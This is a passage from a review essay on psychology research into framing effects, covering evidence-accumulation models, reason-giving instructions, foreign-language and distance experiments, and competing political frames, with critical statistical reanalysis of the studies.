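A simple evidence-accumulation model shows how this works. The person starts with a tally of zero. At each moment the tally changes by an average amount *v*, which is positive if the person leans towards the sure option and negative if the person leans towards the gamble, plus some random noise. The person takes the sure option when the tally reaches *a* and gambles when it reaches −*a*. With the noise set to a standard size, the chance of choosing the sure option and the average time are

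P(sure) = 1/(1 + e^(−2*va*))

average time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*va*)

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as *va* increases. With *a* = 1, the model gives:

| Preference for the sure option (*v*) | Chooses the sure option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |

The same process produces the fast choices and the slow ones. The only difference is the strength of the preference.

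Suppose half of a group leans towards the sure option (*v* = 0.5) and half towards the gamble (*v* = −0.5), and a frame shifts everyone's *v* by 0.5 towards the option it favours. When the frame agrees with a person's preference, *v* is 1 or −1, and the person follows the frame 88% of the time, in 0.76 units of time. When they conflict, they cancel out (*v* = 0), and the person follows the frame half the time, in 1 unit. Across the group, answers that follow the frame take about 0.85 units on average, and answers that go against it take about 0.95. The model includes neither intuition nor deliberation, but a researcher could easily read this difference as evidence that people follow the frame by intuition and resist it by deliberation.

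#### What a deadline does in the model

In the model, people under time pressure settle for less evidence, so *a* falls. Lowering *a* from 1 to 0.5 in the example above reduces the framing gap from 38 points to 23. If the wording exerts a steady pull, time pressure reduces its effect because more of the choices depend on noise. This fits Svenson and Benson's result but not Guo and colleagues'.

To get a larger gap under pressure, the frame has to act early. Suppose it gives the favoured option a head start of *z* and then has no further influence, and people otherwise have no preference. The gap is then

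gap = *z*/*a*

With a head start of 0.1, the gap is 10 points when *a* = 1 and 20 points when *a* = 0.5. More time reduces the gap because later evidence outweighs the head start, even if the person never notices or corrects anything.

Guo and colleagues' result therefore suggests that the frame influenced the choice mainly early on, but it doesn't show why. The cause could be a gut reaction to the word "lose", which deliberation later replaces. Roberts and colleagues describe a dual-process model of this kind, in which an early signal based on the framed amounts gives way to the options' average outcomes. They object that the model takes in all the information at once, although people can look at only one option at a time. The early influence could just as well come from which option people looked at first.

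Asking people how sure they are may help separate easy choices from careless ones. Agranov, Schotter and Trevino (2026) sort choices between lotteries by speed and confidence. A fast answer given with little confidence looks more like a rushed guess than an easy choice. A fast, confident answer is still ambiguous, since intuitions can also feel certain.

### Slowing people down

Most experiments compare hurried people with people who decide slowly. If framing affects the hurried people more, the deadline may account for the whole difference, so the result doesn't show that slowing down helps. Testing the advice to slow down requires a third group that decides at its own pace.

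For *Framing, Fast and Slow*, a 2021 conference poster, Lawson, Larrick and colleagues assigned 1,846 people to decide quickly, slowly or at their normal speed. Everyone answered both wordings of 12 problems, covering six kinds of framing, over two sessions at least a day apart. Half the participants saw one wording of each problem in the first session and the other in the second. The rest saw both wordings side by side, answering half of the problems in each session.

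When people saw the two wordings of a problem on different days, those who decided slowly answered more consistently than those who decided quickly, but neither group differed significantly from people who went at their own pace. When the wordings appeared side by side, people who decided quickly were less consistent than those who went at their own pace. In both cases, people who decided slowly were no more consistent than those who went at their own pace.

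The poster gives significance tests without the groups' average scores, so the size of the differences is unclear. With about 300 people in each of the six groups, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.23 standard deviations between any two of them. It could have missed a smaller benefit from slowing down. The result also applies to people who could already take as long as they liked, and might differ for people who usually decide in a rush.

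Showing people both wordings together made them more consistent. They seem to have formed a preference from the first wording and then matched it, as some of LeBoeuf and Shafir's students did, rather than working out what they really preferred. In a separate study, Lawson and colleagues varied which version of a risky-choice problem came first on the page. When the gain wording came first, more people chose the sure option both times.

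People with higher cognitive reflection or numeracy scores answered more consistently, even when they saw the two wordings on different days. Reflective people's advantage was larger when the wordings appeared side by side, as expected if they are better at noticing that two descriptions match. Their consistent answers don't prove that the first wording influenced them less. Telling people to slow down didn't give them the same advantage.

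## Experiments that ask people to give reasons

Asking people to give reasons, unlike telling them to slow down, gives them a specific task. Several experimenters have reported that it makes framing effects disappear, but most of their evidence is weak, and in other experiments the effects persisted or grew. The results are hard to compare because researchers have used at least four different instructions.

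### Four instructions

Suppose someone reads the gain version of the disease problem, which mentions the 200 people saved but not the 400 who die.

| Instruction | An answer that would satisfy it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| State a reason for your choice | "Programme A definitely saves 200 people" | One reason, perhaps for a choice already made |
| Expect to defend your choice to someone | Nothing in writing | A motive to think harder |
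| List the pros and cons of each option | "B could save everyone, but it might save nobody" | Reasons for and against both options |
| Restate the problem in the other wording | "Under A, 400 people die" | The description that the original wording leaves out |

Only the last instruction requires people to think about deaths. A person can list the pros and cons of both programmes entirely in terms of lives saved. This suggests the hypothesis that giving reasons weakens a framing effect when it brings the other description to mind, and can strengthen the effect when people draw all their reasons from the description they were given.

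### Short reasons

In 1991 Miller and Fagley gave people the disease problem and some monetary gambles, each in one wording, and asked half of them for a rationale. They found a significant framing effect only among people who gave no rationale, and other psychologists came to treat the question as settled. LeBoeuf and Shafir examined the problems individually and found the data much less clear. Two problems produced a framing effect among people who gave no rationale, and one produced an effect only among people who gave one. Several others showed no effect in either condition. The experiment can't show much about what removes a framing effect if most of its problems don't produce one in the first place.

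Takemura's two studies had different results. In the 1994 study, people who justified their choices showed no framing effect. In the 1993 study, 46% of those who gave a justification chose the sure option under the gain wording and 19% did so under the loss wording. This 27-point gap is larger than the average for such problems. Takemura did not count it as a framing effect because most people gambled under both wordings, but LeBoeuf and Shafir rightly do.

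Two earlier studies, Fagley and Miller (1987) and Levin and Chapman (1990), asked all participants for justifications and still found framing effects. Neither had a comparison group, so they could not measure any reduction, but their results show that asking for reasons does not always eliminate framing effects. LeBoeuf and Shafir's experiment was larger than any of these. Giving a short rationale generally made no difference in it, although the framing effect on the cancer problem was larger when participants gave one.

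### Writing a case before choosing

Sieck and Yates (1997) asked people to write a memo to themselves making the best case they could for the option they planned to choose, according to Sieck's *A Simple Way to Make Good Decisions*. The exercise was meant to lead people to explore other ways of framing the problem. Sieck reports that the writers were less biased than the control groups and more confident that they had chosen well.

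People who wrote about the disease problem still had a framing gap of 18 points, compared with the usual average of about 22. LeBoeuf and Shafir add that the writers had 50 minutes to contemplate the problem before they chose. The delay may have prompted more thought or just distracted people from the original wording. Writing also did not remove the framing effect on a second problem, about a scholarship.

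The framing effect makes the gain in confidence hard to justify. If the 18-point figure is accurate, at least 18% of the writers would have argued for the opposite option had they read the other version. Asking people to defend the option they already plan to choose does not reveal this, and writing the memo may make the choice seem better founded than it is.

### Expecting to defend a choice

Sieck and Yates also told some people that they would have to write about their decision after making it. *Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults' Medical Decision Making* (Woodhead, 2006) reports that this group still showed a framing effect on the disease problem. Expecting to explain a choice apparently reduced the effect less than writing about it beforehand.

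*On undesirable consequences of thinking* includes a study in which the experimenters held people accountable for their decisions to motivate them to think. The framing effect was larger among the more motivated people.

Accountability probably makes people think harder without giving them new information, so they just elaborate on the description they were given. That would fit Igou and Bless's finding that extra thought strengthens framing effects only when people have to fill in the scenario themselves. The researchers could have tested this explanation by recording what people added and checking whether it followed the wording.

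### Listing pros and cons

A list of pros and cons should do more to counter a frame because it requires people to consider the option they are inclined to reject. *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making* (Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues, 2008) tested such lists with 102 undergraduates and three vignettes about medical treatments. Some students listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing, while a control group did not. The control group showed a framing effect on two of the three vignettes, and the students who made lists showed no significant effect on either.

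However, each combination of wording and instruction had about 25 students, so the listing group could easily have had a real framing effect that did not reach significance. The gap would have had to shrink by about 40 points for the reduction itself to be statistically significant. The result is encouraging, but it gives little information about how much the lists helped.

Woodhead used the same method with 63 younger adults and 61 older ones, whose average age was 77. Participants chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. In this kind of problem, surgery offers better long-term survival, but some patients die during or soon after the operation, whereas nobody dies during radiation. Surgery is therefore usually more popular when the figures describe survivors than when they describe deaths. Half the participants listed pros and cons. The other half answered questions about unrelated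 topics, such as stress and gum disease, so that both groups put in some effort.

The table gives the share choosing surgery under the survival wording minus the share choosing it under the mortality wording, in percentage points.

| How the figures were presented | Younger, unrelated questions | Younger, pros and cons | Older, unrelated questions | Older, pros and cons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total alive or dead by each date | 38 | 22 | 0 | 45 |
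| Number surviving or dying in each period | 38 | 17 | 43 | 40 |
| Life expectancy | 6 | 18 | 23 | 17 |
| Average | 27 | 19 | 22 | 34 |

Woodhead concluded that the lists protected younger adults but not older ones. The differences among younger adults became non-significant but remained sizeable. The fall from 38 points to 22 has a standard error of about 24 points, so chance could easily have produced it. Across both age groups, the average difference was about 24 points without the lists and 26 with them. The samples are too small to rule out a useful benefit or to show that lists harmed the older group.

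The content of people's reasons may matter more than the act of writing them down. Woodhead noticed that older participants often passed over the figures in the scenario and wrote about friends or relatives, such as a neighbour who had found radiation painful. When Woodhead asked which pieces of information had mattered most, younger adults named 3.3 on average and older adults 1.4. People who write mainly about others' experiences have little chance to notice that 90 survivors out of 100 means 10 deaths.

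Woodhead also tested whether people who listed more relevant reasons were less susceptible to framing, and found no link. But Woodhead counted people as susceptible if they switched treatments between the three ways of presenting the figures. Each person saw only the survival or the mortality wording, so these switches weren't framing effects and the null result is uninformative about framing.

### How wording shapes people's arguments

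The experiments by Wall and colleagues are more informative about what people think of when asked for reasons. The researchers raised the number at risk in the disease problem from 600 to 720 to make the proportions harder to work out. Participants typed their thoughts about the problem one at a time, chose a programme, and then sorted their thoughts into advantages and disadvantages of each programme.

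One study of this kind tested 170 people on the usual problem. Another tested 245 people on a more vivid version about children with Ebola. The gain wording came with a photograph of a child recovering, and the loss wording with a photograph of a child's coffin.

| | Usual problem, gain | Usual problem, loss | Vivid problem, gain | Vivid problem, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order score | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
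| Extra arguments for the sure programme | 1.18 | 0.41 | 1.26 | 0.15 |
| Chose the sure programme | 71% | 55% | 74% | 44% |

The order score is +1 if a person lists every argument for the sure programme before any argument for the gamble, and −1 if they do the opposite. The second row shows the number of arguments for the sure programme minus the number for the gamble. Both measures were higher under the gain wording, as query theory predicts. In the statistical model, this pattern of arguments accounted for about three fifths of the wording's effect on choice in the first study and about half in the second.

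These figures don't prove that the arguments caused the choices. Someone who has already privately decided on the gamble will naturally start with reasons for it. People also sorted their thoughts after choosing, so they may have counted ambiguous thoughts as support for the option they had just picked.

#### Changing the order of the arguments

Two larger experiments, with 534 and 576 people, dealt with this problem by controlling the order. Everyone had to give arguments for both programmes, but the researchers randomly assigned which programme came first. The published regression results imply roughly these framing gaps, shown beside the gaps from the studies in which people listed their thoughts freely:

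| | Option favoured by the wording first | Other option first | Free order (separate study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual problem | 40 points | 17 points | 16 points |
| Vivid problem | 38 points | 15 points | 30 points |

The order made a difference of about 23 points in both experiments, and neither result is likely to be due to chance. This is the best evidence that how people give reasons can change a framing effect, because the samples were fairly large and both groups did the same amount of work.

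It is less clear that starting with the other option reduces framing below its ordinary level. The gap averaged about 23 points when people listed arguments freely. Starting with the other option lowered it by only 7 points, which could be due to chance, while starting with the favoured option raised it by about 16. These figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive, but arguing for the favoured option first may increase framing more than arguing for the other option first reduces it. None of the four studies included a group that listed nothing, so they can't show whether listing arguments is better than simply choosing.

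The effect of order has other possible explanations. People may have taken the instruction to start with one programme as a hint to choose it. Wall and colleagues doubt this because, in related research, people who did not want to follow an imposed order ignored it. They also acknowledge that arguing in an unnatural order may confuse people and push choices towards an even split. In the first experiment, the estimated share choosing the sure programme did move closer to 50% under both wordings, from about 77% to 65% under one and from about 37% to 48% under the other. Either the order of the arguments or confusion could have produced this shift.

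#### Emotional tone

Wall and colleagues also used a text-analysis program to score the emotional tone of each argument. "Too many will die" scored −1.38, for example, and "I do not like gambling" scored −0.11. For each person, they subtracted the average score of the arguments about the gamble from the average score of the arguments about the sure programme. This difference was more favourable to the sure programme under the gain wording than under the loss wording.

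Tone predicted choice less well than the order and number of arguments did. Wall and colleagues report that tone predicted choice on its own, but the published coefficient is less than twice its standard error, which does not match the very low p-value given with it. Once the analysis included the order and number of arguments, tone no longer predicted choice. Reversing the order of the arguments also changed people's choices without significantly changing the tone. Participants' ratings of their own feelings, such as fear and sadness, did not predict choice either.

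The tone scores may partly reflect vocabulary. A person who repeats the problem's words will write "saved" after one version and "die" after the other, and the program will score the arguments differently even if the person feels the same about both. That would mean people build their reasons from the description they were given.

### Testing the missing-description hypothesis

The most direct way to test the hypothesis is to give people the other description before they choose. Bernstein, Chapman and Elstein did something similar in 1999. According to Woodhead, participants imagined having a disease that would kill them in about two years. A drug would let them live for about 20 years, but they had to combine it with one of two supplementary drugs, each of which caused another life-shortening disease. One group read about the effects of the supplementary drugs separately, and another read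 the resulting total lifespans. The format affected decisions, but less so among people who saw both formats before choosing.

The other results fit the hypothesis to varying degrees:

| Result | Did people have to consider the missing description? | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues: smaller effect when people saw both formats | Yes | Good |
| Igou and Bless: more thought enlarged the effect when people had to fill out the scenario | No | Good, if their additions followed the wording |
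| LeBoeuf and Shafir: little change from a short rationale | No | Good |
| Almashat and colleagues: no significant effect after listing pros and cons | No, but the task encouraged it | Fair |
| Woodhead: no overall reduction from the same task | No, but the task encouraged it | Unclear |
| Miller and Fagley (1991), Takemura (1994): no significant effect after a rationale | No | Poor |
| Sieck and Yates: smaller gap after a one-sided memo | No | Poor, unless people restated the problem during the 50 minutes |
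| Wall and colleagues: the order of arguments changed the gap | No, in either order | Poor |

Miller and Fagley's data were too inconsistent to count for much against the hypothesis, and the long delay complicates Sieck and Yates's result. The experiments on order are a bigger problem. Everyone in them argued for both programmes, but the gap more than doubled when people argued for the favoured programme first. The hypothesis could explain this only if people who started with the other programme were also more likely to think of the missing outcomes. Otherwise, the order of reasons has its own effect, as query theory holds, and the missing description is at most part of the explanation.

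Researchers could check this by counting how many people who saw the gain wording mention the deaths in their written reasons, and how many who saw the loss wording mention the survivors. An instruction that reduces the framing gap should also increase those mentions. To show that the mentions themselves reduce the gap, an experimenter would have to assign some people to restate the problem and others to spend the same time giving reasons in the original terms.

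Even if the hypothesis is right, the benefit is likely to be modest. DeKay and Dou still found roughly half the usual framing effect when they described both programmes completely to everyone. Let *q* be the share of people who think of the missing description, and suppose that the gap is 30 points among people who don't and 15 among people who do. Then

gap = (1 − *q*) × 30 + *q* × 15

If asking for reasons raised *q* from 0.2 to 0.6, the gap would fall from 27 points to 21. A single-frame experiment would need about 8,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction, many times more than any of these studies had.

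Giving reasons could also help some people and make others more susceptible. Suppose it raised *q* only to 0.5, and the people who kept to the original description became more convinced by it, so that their gap grew from 30 points to 39. The overall gap would be

0.5 × 39 + 0.5 × 15 = 27

exactly what it was before. LeBoeuf and Shafir's finding of no change on most problems could conceal opposite effects of this kind, and an average across everyone would never reveal them.

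## Experiments with foreign languages and psychological distance

Some experimenters have reduced framing effects without asking people to think harder. They presented the problem in a foreign language or had people choose for a stranger. Both changes might make people deliberate more, but they might also dull people's feelings about the outcomes or make them pay less attention.

### The foreign-language effect

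Keysar, Hayakawa and An (2012), in *The Foreign-Language Effect*, gave versions of the disease problem to students who had learned a foreign language mainly in class. Each student saw one wording, and chance decided whether it was in their native or foreign language. The last three samples in the table read about 600,000 jobs at risk instead of lives. In the first sample, 77% chose the sure option under the gain wording and 47% under the loss wording when the problem was in English. For the second and third samples, and for Japanese, the published test statistics imply approximate gaps:

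| Students | Native language | Framing gap | Foreign language | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 in the United States | English | 30 points | Japanese | 3 points |
| 144 in South Korea | Korean | 40 points | English | −3 points |
| 103 in Paris | English | 32 points | French | −6 points |
| 56 in Chicago | Not tested | | Spanish | 4 points |

Across the first three samples, the framing gap was about 36 points smaller in the foreign language, with a standard error of about 10, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the average foreign-language gap has a margin of error of about 14 points, so a modest framing effect could have remained.

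#### The meta-analyses

Circi, Gatti and colleagues (2021), in *The foreign language effect on decision-making*, combined 47 experiments, 38 on moral choices and nine on risk. They concluded that using a foreign language makes people less averse to risk. This doesn't show that it reduces framing effects, because people could gamble more under both wordings while the gap between the wordings stayed the same.

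*Decision-making depends on language* (Del Maschio, Crespi and colleagues, 2022) combined 91 experiments with 13,886 participants. It estimated an odds ratio of 1.34 in favour of less biased choices in a foreign language (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 1.6). If half of people make the biased choice in their native language, about 43% would do so in a foreign one. However, 79% of the experiments used moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one man off a footbridge to save five others, and only nine experiments used the disease problem.

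For framing problems, Del Maschio and colleagues counted only choices under the loss wording, but the framing gap is the difference between those choices and choices under the gain wording. In their six comparisons on the disease problem from after 2012, taken together, 68% of people gambled under the loss wording in their native language and 56% did in a foreign language. The framing gap would be 12 points smaller in the foreign language if choices under the gain wording stayed the same, but it would not shrink if people became equally more likely to choose the sure option under both wordings.

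The researchers also ran Egger's test, which checks whether less precise studies tend to report larger effects, a sign of publication bias. The result was not significant (p > 0.3). This is limited reassurance, because they included only published articles and found no imprecise studies with null or opposite results.

Results also varied a lot between experiments. Del Maschio and colleagues expected 95% of similar future studies to have odds ratios between 0.29 and 6.11. Odds ratios should be compared on a logarithmic scale, where 0.5 is as far from 1 as 2 is. On that scale, the range implies that about a third of similar studies would have a true effect in the opposite direction. Del Maschio and colleagues instead inferred that the great majority of future studies should find the effect, because most of the range lies above 1 on a linear scale.

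At least one of their entries also looks reversed. It lists only 6 of 33 Korean students as gambling under the loss wording in Korean. That would mean 82% chose the sure option, so the gap could be at most 18 points, but Keysar and colleagues' statistics imply a gap of about 40. Correcting one entry in 91 would hardly change the average.

#### Later experiments

Experiments that measured the whole framing gap have given mixed results. In 2016 Winskel and colleagues tested Thai speakers in Thai and English. *The framing effect in a monetary gambling task is robust* (Korn, Heekeren and Oganian, 2019) reports that English reduced the framing effect on the disease problem and on a written problem about a financial crisis. English made no difference to gambles shown as pie charts with only a few words.

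In another 2016 study, Oganian, Korn and Heekeren found that German speakers showed framing effects on the disease problem in both their native and foreign languages. The effect was smaller when the instructions and the problem were in different languages, whichever language came first. Korn and colleagues then tested whether switching languages also reduced framing effects in pie-chart gambles. Among 442 online participants, the framing effect was 18 to 21 points in German and 18 points in English or French, and switching made no significant difference.

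Two further online experiments, with 475 and 503 speakers of English and Spanish, used the written disease problem and did not find a smaller framing effect in the foreign language. In the second experiment, using a foreign language changed answers to the footbridge dilemma, so the null result on framing is unlikely to mean that the change of language was ineffective in general. The 2012 study, in which the framing effect disappeared, now looks like it found an unusually large reduction, and the true effect of a foreign language on the disease problem may be small or limited to certain groups of speakers.

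### Three explanations

Keysar and colleagues proposed that a foreign language creates distance, which could work by weakening emotion or by encouraging more careful thought. A less flattering possibility is that some people understand the problem poorly and answer at random. These explanations make different predictions:

| Test | Weaker emotion | More careful thought | Poorer comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
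| Unemotional problems with a right answer | No change | More right answers | Fewer right answers |
| Unemotional framing problems | Little change in the gap | Smaller gap | Smaller gap if the text is hard to read |
| Fluent speakers who feel less in the foreign language | Smaller gap | Smaller gap only if they also think harder | Little change in the gap |

The first test counts against the explanation that a foreign language makes people think more carefully. If it made people check their intuitions, it should help with abstract problems and the interpretation of statistics, but a 2026 review chapter, *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making*, reports that it tends to make no difference to either. *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making* (2018) used problems of this kind, including some in which people often neglect background probabilities. Korn and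 colleagues' participants answered slightly more slowly in the foreign language, but their framing effect was no smaller.

Weaker emotion fits those null results better, and people often react less strongly to emotional words in a language they learned at school. But the financial crisis problem was meant to be less emotional than the disease problem, and English still reduced its framing effect. Del Maschio and colleagues also describe a 2020 study in which Miozzo and colleagues tested people fluent in both Italian and Venetian, a regional language. The two languages produced similar emotional responses, yet on the loss version of the disease problem, 64% chose the gamble in Italian and 36% chose it in Venetian. *Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect* (2023), a review of the possible mechanisms, notes that reduced arousal usually did not predict the change in people's decisions.

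The evidence on comprehension is mixed. In another 2020 study, Swedish speakers who spoke English well gambled 72% of the time under the loss wording in both languages. A separate group gambled 71% of the time in Swedish and 52% in French, which they spoke less well. Poor comprehension would produce this drop, but weaker emotion could too. However, the Venetian speakers were fluent, and Del Maschio and colleagues found no overall relationship between proficiency and the size of the effect.

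#### How random answers shrink the gap

As in the comparison of more and less numerate people, random answers can imitate resistance to framing, because they shrink the gap in proportion to the share of people who give them. Starting from the percentages for students who read the problem in English, random answers would have this effect:

| Share answering at random | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Framing gap |
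|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77% | 47% | 30 points |
| 20% | 72% | 48% | 24 points |
| 40% | 66% | 48% | 18 points |
| 60% | 61% | 49% | 12 points |
| 90% | 53% | 50% | 3 points |

The gap shrinks just as much if random answerers favour the first option, as long as they favour it equally under both wordings.

About 90% of the students reading Japanese would have had to answer at random to produce the 3-point gap. That is hard to believe, since Keysar and colleagues tested the students' comprehension beforehand, had them translate the problem afterwards, and excluded those who had misunderstood it.

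They also ran a control experiment in Spanish, in which 28 students chose between saving only 1,000 jobs for sure and a two-thirds chance of saving all 600,000. Only 14% chose the sure option, compared with 75% of those who read the usual gain version. If everyone who chose it was answering at random, about as many random answerers would have chosen the gamble, so 29% of the group would have answered at random. That would cut a 30-point framing gap to about 21 points. With so few students, the true share choosing the sure option could be as high as 33%, which would imply 65% random answers and a gap of about 10 points. Random answering is therefore a poor explanation for the near-total disappearance of the effect, but it could easily reduce the effect by a few points.

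Keysar and colleagues' betting experiments are also evidence against random answering. Korean students accepted 57% of favourable bets in Korean and 67% in English. American students betting real dollars accepted 54% in English and 71% in Spanish. Random answering in the foreign language would have moved acceptance towards 50%.

The control is less able to detect a consistent misreading. A student who read both versions as being about jobs saved would pass it and still show no framing effect. The answers in Spanish are consistent with such a misreading, since 75% chose the sure option under the gain wording and 71% under the loss wording. The translation check makes a misreading less likely, but a student who translated "lost" correctly when asked might still have overlooked it while choosing.

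### Choosing for someone else

People may also react less emotionally to an outcome that affects a stranger. Ziegler and Tunney (2015), in *Who's been framed?*, had 73 students choose between sure sums and gambles, worded as money kept or lost. Each student made one set of choices for their own payment and another for an anonymous participant's.

| | For themselves | For another participant |
|---|---|---|
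| Gambled, gain wording | 36.5% | 39.9% |
| Gambled, loss wording | 60.9% | 57.9% |
| Framing gap | 24.4 points | 18.0 points |

The gap fell by about 6 points, or 0.35 standard deviations. This reduction is unlikely to be due to chance, but most of the framing effect remained. Ziegler and Tunney attribute the reduction to weaker emotion. They also suggest that people don't know what a stranger would count as a gain or loss, or that they expect to have to justify a stranger's results. The last suggestion is doubtful, because making people accountable has not reliably reduced framing effects in other experiments.

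Carelessness would explain the figures equally well. If students had answered at random on 26% of the trials on which they chose for another person, they would have gambled 40% of the time under the gain wording and 58% under the loss wording, which is almost exactly what they did. As with the numeracy figures, this close match is only weak evidence of random answering. The experiment also included trials on which one option was much better, and comparing mistakes on those trials would help to show whether carelessness was the cause.

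Other studies partly agree. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Decisions for Others Are Less Risk-Averse in the Gain Frame*, found that people avoided risk less in gain situations, and sought it less in loss situations, when choosing for a stranger than when choosing for themselves. When they chose for a friend, only their choices about losses differed. The meta-analysis *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* found that both tendencies were also weaker in financial decisions made for others. Across all kinds of decision, people took fewer risks for others in loss frames but not in gain frames. That would still shrink the framing gap, but only through greater caution about losses.

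*The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making* found the opposite in a 2024 experiment with 68 people, who learned about the options through experience. When they chose for others, average risk scores were 0.82 with a gain frame and 1.47 with a loss frame. When they chose for themselves, the scores were 1.69 and about 1.57. The frame therefore made a clear difference only in choices for others. Mayiwar's study of Norwegian professionals found almost no differences between choices for oneself and for others. Choosing for a stranger may reduce framing in money gambles, but the reduction is small and doesn't appear reliably elsewhere.

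### Far-off events and third-person views

Raue and colleagues varied how far away a decision was in time, in place or socially. Mayiwar and Björklund (2021) report in *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* that distance reduced framing effects in several of these experiments, which included students, physicians and hotel managers. The range of participants gives the result some breadth, but people may also pay less attention to a remote scenario.

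However, findings on temporal distance are inconsistent. *The Influence of Trait Emotion and Spatial Distance on Risky Choice* (2022) describes earlier research in which framing was weak when the event was close in time, the reverse of what the distance account predicts. It also suggests that a problem about a gas explosion produced no clear framing effect because the participants lived far from any coal mine. This is weak evidence because the explosion problem differed from the disease problem in many other ways.

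Research on taking an outsider's view of oneself mostly concerns aspects of risk other than framing. In *Self-Distancing Reduces Probability-Weighting Biases* (2018), 236 students put values on lotteries, some while adopting a distant observer's perspective. Those who did weighted the probabilities more accurately, but the study did not test framing by describing the same lottery in two ways. Mayiwar and Björklund asked people to reflect on a current source of fear or anger, either from within the experience or from a distance. Distance did not change how these emotions affected risk taking, although an exploratory analysis linked it to less fear and more optimistic estimates of risk. Less fear could change people's answers under both wordings of a problem without reducing the difference between them.

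Neither foreign-language nor distance experiments show that deliberation reduces framing effects. They give somewhat better support to the idea that framing effects can shrink without deliberation, because weaker feelings, misreading and inattention could each produce the smaller gaps. To test whether deliberation is responsible, researchers could ask people in both language conditions to write down their thoughts. If it is, foreign-language readers of the gain wording should mention the deaths more often than native-language readers do, and a demanding memory task should restore the framing effect in the foreign language.

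## Survey experiments with competing political frames

Someone who thinks alone about a framed message has to notice what it leaves out, but in politics an opponent often points it out. If one side presents a rally as a matter of free speech and the other warns of violence, a voter can think of both concerns without a good memory or much effort. Hearing both sides might therefore shrink a framing effect even among people who don't reflect.

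Almost all of this research concerns emphasis framing. Brugman and Burgers catalogued 372 political framing experiments in 2018 and found that only 10% used equivalent wordings, according to Sahn, Stoker and Lerman in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*. One exception is Druckman's 2004 experiment, which tested counterframes and conversation together. With emphasis frames, a smaller effect might mean that people weighed both sides, or only that the effects of two opposing frames cancelled out.

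### Hearing both sides at once

In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Sniderman and Theriault asked Americans whether they would allow a hate group to hold a political rally. 85% were in favour when the question began by mentioning the importance of free speech, compared with 45% when it began with the risk of violence. In a second experiment, people tended to support more government spending on the poor if the question described it as a chance for poor people to get ahead, and to oppose it if the question mentioned higher taxes.

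Participants who heard both frames tended to choose the side that fitted their broader political principles. Sniderman and Theriault concluded that one-sided experiments exaggerate how easily politicians can manipulate the public, because real debates usually have two sides.

The average level of support can't show whether this happened. Suppose half of the public cares more about free speech and half cares more about public order. In the following example, only the 85% and 45% are real figures:

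| Share who would allow the rally | People who put free speech first | People who put order first | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-speech frame | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Violence frame | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| No frame | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Both frames, if their effects cancel out | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Both frames, if people apply their own priorities | 90% | 40% | 65% |

Overall support is 65% in both of the last two rows. If the effects cancel out, people answer as they would have without any frame. If people apply their own priorities, the difference between the two groups grows from 10 points to 50. Sniderman and Theriault's finding resembles the last row, so it is better evidence for competition than a return to the average would be.

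If competing frames bring answers closer to people's principles, that still doesn't show that people thought harder. A respondent may treat a single opening phrase as a hint about the expected answer, and a second phrase pointing the other way would remove the hint. The respondent would then fall back on a familiar position without weighing the arguments. A frame can also work as a political label, so someone who hears "higher taxes" may recognise the conservative side and join it at once. Answers that match a person's principles are more predictable, but they are better considered only if the person has also thought about how those principles apply to the case.

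#### What people write down

In a 2005 experiment, Brewer and Gross studied how frames affect people's thoughts about school vouchers, which let parents spend public money on private schooling. They gave people one value-based frame, two competing frames or none, and asked them to write down their thoughts. The frames influenced which value people wrote about. People who received one or both frames also wrote fewer thoughts than people who received neither.

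This counts against the idea that competition works by making people think more. Two frames supply two considerations, but people who see them may look less for their own. The frames could even make other ideas harder to think of, as query theory would predict.

Someone who lists few thoughts may still have reasoned well. One person might write a single sentence explaining why vouchers would help poor children more than they would harm public schools, while another writes five unconnected remarks. To tell whether competing frames improve reasoning, researchers would have to count thoughts and also score whether each person addresses the opposing argument.

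### Strong and weak frames

If people evaluate competing arguments, better arguments should have more influence than worse ones. Chong and Druckman tested this in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) with two experiments on students and other adults, one about a proposal to manage urban growth and the other about an extremist group's request to hold a rally.

A separate group first rated how persuasive various arguments were. For the growth proposal, the strong frames were the protection of open space on one side and the economic costs on the other. The weak frames were that the plan would build a sense of community and that voters were not competent to decide such matters. In the main experiment, some participants saw one frame, some saw the same frame repeatedly, and others saw opposing frames of equal or unequal strength.

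A frame's strength mattered more than its repetition. Strong frames moved opinion, while weak ones did little even when repeated. Two opposing strong frames tended to offset each other. When people saw a strong frame and an opposing weak one, opinion moved towards the strong frame, and in some cases the weak frame backfired, apparently because the comparison made its side look worse.

In these results, the content of an argument mattered more than the number of times it was mentioned, which is hard to explain if people merely add up the messages on each side. If each mention of a frame moved support by 5 points whatever its content, two mentions of the weak community argument and one mention of economic costs would raise support for the growth plan by 5 points. People were evaluating the arguments at least to some extent, and a weak counterargument gives little protection against a strong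 frame.

However, "strong" here means only that people found an argument persuasive. Chong and Druckman warned elsewhere that a frame can be strong because it draws on exaggeration or prejudice, without being a better argument. If fear of violence is persuasive, a frame about violence can outweigh a sound but dull reply about the low rate of violence at past rallies. Competition would then favour the more frightening message, so a strong frame could win for reasons other than careful evaluation.

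Frames can also carry new facts. McLeod, Choung and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating a Diverse Paradigm*, found that 74% of political communication studies of framing treated the frame as a feature of the whole message, such as an entire news story. Two such stories may differ in facts and arguments as well as emphasis. In a 2015 working paper, Leeper and Slothuus argued that information changes opinions more than emphasis does. If so, a counterframe may help mainly by giving people new information, and an equally one-sided reply without any would help less.

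### Frames that arrive weeks apart

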